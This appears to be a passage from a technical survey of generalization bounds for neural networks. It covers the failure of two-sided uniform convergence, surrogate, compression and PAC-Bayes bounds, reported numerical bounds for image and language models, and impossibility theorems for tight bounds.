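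The published bounds rose as the number of training examples, m, increased. They have √m in the denominator, but their numerators contain two quantities that grew with m. The distance between the final weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input grew in proportion to m. The bounds therefore grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as many examples, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8.

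The growth of the bounds depends on the training method. These networks updated their weights after every example, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behave better with larger batches. But a bound that rises while the error falls can't explain the drop, so they asked whether any uniform bound could do better.

### A classifier for which every two-sided uniform bound fails

The paper's main example uses a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal features and a large number N of noise features, and its label is +1 or −1. The signal features equal a fixed vector of length 2/√m for label +1 and the opposite vector for label −1. The noise features are Gaussian, independent of each other and of the label, and their squares add up to about 32. The learner starts with all weights at 0 and adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. It predicts the sign of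 the weighted sum of an input's features.

We can work out what happens to different inputs when N is 1,000 times m:

- On any input, the signal features add 4 to the weighted sum in the direction of the correct label.
- On a new input, the noise features add a random amount that is typically about 1 in size. The prediction is almost always right.
- On a training input, the weights already contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32 in the correct direction. The training error is 0.
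- Now take a training input, reverse the sign of all its noise features, and keep its signal features and label. The noise now contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the prediction is wrong.

Nagarajan and Kolter call the data set of all these altered inputs the noise-negated version of the sample. The classifier misclassifies every example in it. They use this data set to show that even the tightest possible uniform bound fails, although that bound covers only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples.

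1. A uniform bound may ignore some samples, with a total probability of at most δ. But it must ignore the same samples for every classifier.
2. A Gaussian number is as likely to be x as −x, so the noise-negated version of a random sample has the same distribution as the sample itself. If δ is below 1/4, there is a probability of more than 1/2 that the bound ignores neither a random sample nor its noise-negated version.
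3. With high probability, the classifier trained on a random sample has a true error below ε and misclassifies the entire noise-negated sample. Some sample must therefore have all these properties at once.
4. On the noise-negated sample, this classifier has an empirical error of 1 and a true error below ε. The uniform bound has to cover that difference, so it is at least 1 − ε.

Discarding more classifiers doesn't help, because every classifier left in the set already has a true error below ε. Setting the noise weights to 0 would produce a simple classifier with a good bound, but that bound would not apply to the classifier the learner returned.

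Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. Their inputs had 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on m examples, with m between about 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√m. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label to match. The new data set again has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it.

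The learned boundary bends around each training point and so mislabels the nearest point on the other sphere. These bends occupy so little of the space that a random test point almost never falls in one. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which keeps test error low, but has many small irregularities, which make uniform convergence fail. Their proof covers particular constructed problems and networks trained without explicit regularization, so its extension to ordinary networks is still a conjecture.

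### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can lie from true error in either direction. Certifying a model only requires ruling out a training error far below the true error. That can't happen in the linear example, because every classifier that training produces has a true error below ε, so its training error can't be more than ε too low on any sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover one-sided bounds, but existing techniques yield two-sided bounds, and they consider it difficult to make them one-sided. In the linear example, a one-sided bound is easy to prove only if we already know that the true errors are small, which is what the bound was supposed to establish.

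A related approach bounds the true error only for hypotheses with zero training error. A fixed hypothesis with a true error above ε fits m examples perfectly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in a finite class that fits the whole sample has a true error of at most ln(|H|/δ)/m. The noise-negated sample doesn't rule out this approach, because the classifier doesn't fit it. For a million rules, 3,501 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.005, a tenth of the margin from two-sided uniform convergence. For the network with a million 32-bit parameters, though, it is about 370, so a useful bound still requires a much smaller class.

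Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that the technique can still do part of the work if we apply it to a substitute, or surrogate, for the learned model. They split the generalization gap of the learned model h, using any surrogate Q:

gap of h = (true error of h − true error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h).

Uniform convergence then has to handle only the gap of Q. The other two terms need separate arguments.

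One example from Negrea and colleagues is linear regression with more features than examples. The learner returns the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly, including the noise in the labels. Under certain conditions on the features, its true error nevertheless approaches the variance of the noise, which is the lowest error possible. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence can't explain this, even if it covers only the predictors that training produces on two-thirds of samples. They therefore use a surrogate, the predictor that the same method would return if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence does hold for these surrogates, and a known result limits how much worse the learned predictor is than the surrogate.

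Their other example resembles that of Nagarajan and Kolter. Each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are 1. The learner is wrong only on strings whose opposite, with every bit flipped, was in the sample. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of each training string at random, which leaves its expected true error the same as the learner's. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 10 bits still gives a vacuous bound on the expected gap, but redrawing 20 gives a bound of about 0.014.

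In both examples, constructing the surrogate requires knowing something about D, either the noise-free labels or how the bits are distributed. The method therefore helps explain why a learner works but does not give a user a numerical bound for a particular network. Later researchers computed such bounds with surrogates that a user can build.

### Bounds based on description length

The finite-class bound treats all hypotheses alike, so a user pays for the size of the whole class. It is possible to give some hypotheses a smaller margin than others:

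1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that describes each hypothesis by a string of bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. If C(h) is the length of the description of h, the numbers 2^(−C(h)) then add up to at most 1.
2. Allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ·2^(−C(h)), and apply Hoeffding's inequality to it separately.
3. By the union bound, the total failure probability is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

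L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((C(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

This bound is uniform convergence with a different margin for each hypothesis. It holds for any hypothesis the learner returns, however the learner found it. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that takes 1,000 bytes to describe has a margin of 0.215. The bound is useful only if someone can find a network with both low training error and a short description, which is why it is called a compression bound.

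PAC-Bayes bounds generalize the idea. The user fixes a probability distribution P over hypotheses, the prior, before seeing the data. After training, the user chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, and makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. In the version that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) describe in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error under Q is at most the average training error plus

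√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1)).

The relative entropy KL(Q‖P), the average over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), measures how much Q differs from P. Suppose P is uniform over 2²⁰ settings of the weights, and 2¹² of them work equally well. Specifying one setting takes 20 bits, but a Q that is uniform over all the good ones has a relative entropy equivalent to 8 bits. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore smaller when small changes to the weights do little harm.

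Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that such a bound holds on average over the hypotheses the learner might return from a given sample, so one particular draw could be worse. Single-draw bounds cover the hypothesis actually drawn.

### Numbers for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy were the first to get a non-vacuous bound for a modern network with many more parameters than examples. They reduced MNIST to two labels and trained networks with millions of parameters on tens of thousands of images. Starting from the weights SGD had found, they used gradient descent again to find a Gaussian distribution over the weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. The resulting error bounds were between 16% and 22%, while held-out data gave a bound of about 3%. These bounds apply to a randomized network that draws new weights for every prediction, not to the original network.

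*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended the method to larger problems by compressing standard networks and bounding the error of the compressed versions. For ImageNet the bound was 96.5%, just below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 categories. The paper calls its bounds far from tight and estimates that a sharp one would need networks about ten times smaller.

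Lotfi and colleagues achieved much stronger compression. They trained each network by adjusting a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the weights. They rounded these numbers to a few levels, which they also learned, and stored them with a code that uses fewer bits for common levels. The bits for the list and the levels make up the description of the network. Using priors fixed before seeing any data, they bounded the compressed networks' error at 11.6% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet.

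Lotfi and colleagues also report much smaller bounds of 1.4%, 16.6% and 40.9% for the same data sets, using data-dependent priors. They build each prior by training on part of the data, then compute the bound on the rest. To check how much of the improvement comes from the prior alone, they measure the error of the prior's network on the rest of the data, without further training, and apply Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting limits are as good as or better than the earlier published bounds with data-dependent priors. These limits are test-set bounds, so most of the gain comes from holding data out. Lotfi and colleagues therefore prefer data-independent priors for explaining why networks generalize.

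*Position* (2025) questions even those explanations. The compressed networks have a large training error, which the originals usually don't, and this error makes up most of the bound. The relative-entropy term also stays almost constant as the training set grows, although a good measure of difficulty should change with the amount of data. The paper concludes that such a bound arguably measures how good the compression is. The bound still holds for the compressed network, but this objection weakens any conclusion about the original one.

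*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives bounds for the original network. The idea is close to that of Negrea and colleagues, but a user can compute every part of the bound. Whenever the original network is wrong, either a surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so the original's true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability of disagreement. A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error, and counting disagreements on fresh unlabeled examples limits the probability of disagreement.

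They trained a ResNet18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 5.84%. The table gives the bounds on its true error at 99% confidence.

| Method | Bound on the error of the original network |
|---|---|
| Earlier bound based on the size of the weights | About 4·10²¹% |
| Earlier bound based on dividing up the inputs | 90.6% |
| Compressed surrogate | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 28.1% |
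| Surrogate trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 17.4% |

On MNIST, where the original network's test error was 0.5%, the compressed surrogate gave 3.45%. The best method in the table applies a test-set bound to its surrogate, and the compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates benefited from pretraining on part of the data. With 10,000 labeled test images, Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a limit of about 7.4% for the ResNet18, so the new method is most attractive when unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

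### Numbers for language models

Language models have many more parameters, but their training sets are also larger. According to Bazinet and colleagues, Lotfi and colleagues extended their compression bounds in 2024 to losses that can take values other than 0 and 1. Lotfi and colleagues combined the random matrix with low-rank adapters, which change a layer's weights through two small matrices. A user who starts from someone else's trained model can fix it in advance and describe only the changes to it.

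A language model's loss is usually measured in bits, and is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features active in a learned dictionary, roughly 24,000 for GPT-2 Small, rather than by its number of weights. With a calibration sample of 200,000, the bound on GPT-2 Small's loss is 14.84 bits, compared with 7.37 bits for its loss on the sample and 15.62 bits for guessing uniformly among all tokens. With a sample of 32,000, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than uniform guessing. For Gemma-2B, the larger sample gives a bound of 13.60 bits against a loss of 6.43. The bounds from the larger sample are better than random guessing, but a model with losses that high would be of little use.

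Another approach keeps the weights fixed and bounds the quality of an optimized prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that a uniform prior over prompts can still give a vacuous bound when examples are few. For prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform prior uses about 780 bits per prompt, so with 200 examples the margin is about 1.17, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The paper gets non-vacuous bounds by using more informative priors, which give some prompts a higher probability, so those prompts take fewer bits to describe.

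The tightest of these results for large language models comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, and trained it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train a "teacher" with ordinary adapters, with no limit on the length of its description.
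2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher, changing only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, which is 3,984 numbers in all.
3. Round these numbers to five levels and encode them.

A complete description of the student's changes takes less than a kilobyte. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

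Zhu and colleagues had to account for randomness in both the choice of questions and the model's choice of words. They wrote each answer as a fixed function of the question, the student and random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the student. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the questions and to the noise. With 64 answers per question, the noise adds little.

| Task | Training questions | Description of the changes, in bits | Margin below measured accuracy |
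|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | About 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | About 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | About 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | About 6.0 points |

The margins in the last column come from the paper's formula at 95% confidence and agree with the reported range of 6 to 11 points. On database queries, the base model was right 4% of the time and the student 64%. A slightly looser version of the calculation guarantees the student at least 56% accuracy, so the training produced an ability that carries over to new questions.

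A held-out set would still give a better number. Zhu and colleagues estimated the student's accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training questions. If they had kept that many questions out of training, the margin would have been about 1.9 points. This would have taken less than 1% of the mathematics data, and the bound would also have covered the more accurate teacher.

The bound also requires the base model to be independent of the training questions. If its earlier training data included some of them, the model could answer them correctly without using any bits of the description, and the guarantee would fail. Like the other bounds, this one assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. According to Zhu and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

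| Source | What the bound covers | Bound | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomized network, two-label MNIST, error | 16–22% | About 3% from held-out data |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed network, CIFAR-10, error | 58.2% | 16.6% with a prior trained on part of the data |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Original ResNet18, CIFAR-10, error | 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate | Test error of 5.84% |
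| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | GPT-2 Small, loss in bits | 14.84 | 7.37 on the sample |
| Zhu and colleagues | Compressed changes to a fixed model, accuracy | 6–11 points below measured accuracy | 1.9 points with 4,096 held-out questions |

### Limits on tight bounds

Better compression may narrow these differences, but no method can remove them for every problem. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that when a class is rich enough to fit any labels, no bound computed only from the sample and the learned hypothesis can be tight (close to the true error) for all learners and distributions.

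Suppose there are 100m equally likely inputs, and someone labels each by a fair coin flip and then keeps the labels fixed. The learner sees m examples. Consider two learners:

- A lucky learner happens to return exactly the correct labeling, whatever the sample. Its true error is 0.
- A memorizing learner copies the labels in the sample and flips its own coins for all other inputs. Its true error is about 0.495.

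In both cases the hypothesis looks like a list of coin flips that agrees with the sample perfectly. Pairs of sample and hypothesis occur with the same probabilities for the two learners, so any bound computed from the pair has the same distribution for both. A valid bound must usually be at least about 0.49 for the memorizing learner, so it is usually that large for the lucky learner too, even though the lucky learner's true error is 0.

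Knowing which learner produced the hypothesis would settle this case, but Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if a learner does well on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on every distribution, even a bound that takes the learner into account. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe a problem in which most bounds based on relative entropy fail, although uniform stability gives a good one.

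Compression bounds are consistent with these theorems because they are tight only in favorable cases. Fewer than 2^(C+1) labelings can have descriptions of at most C bits, so very few of the 2^(100m) possible labelings have a short description. A compression bound is small when the learner finds a hypothesis that fits the data and has a short description in a code fixed beforehand. Choosing the code means guessing which patterns the data will contain, much as choosing H does.

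We can use a test set without making such a bet. If we check both learners' hypotheses on ten fresh labeled examples, the lucky learner's hypothesis makes no mistakes, while the memorizing learner's has about a one in a thousand chance of making none.
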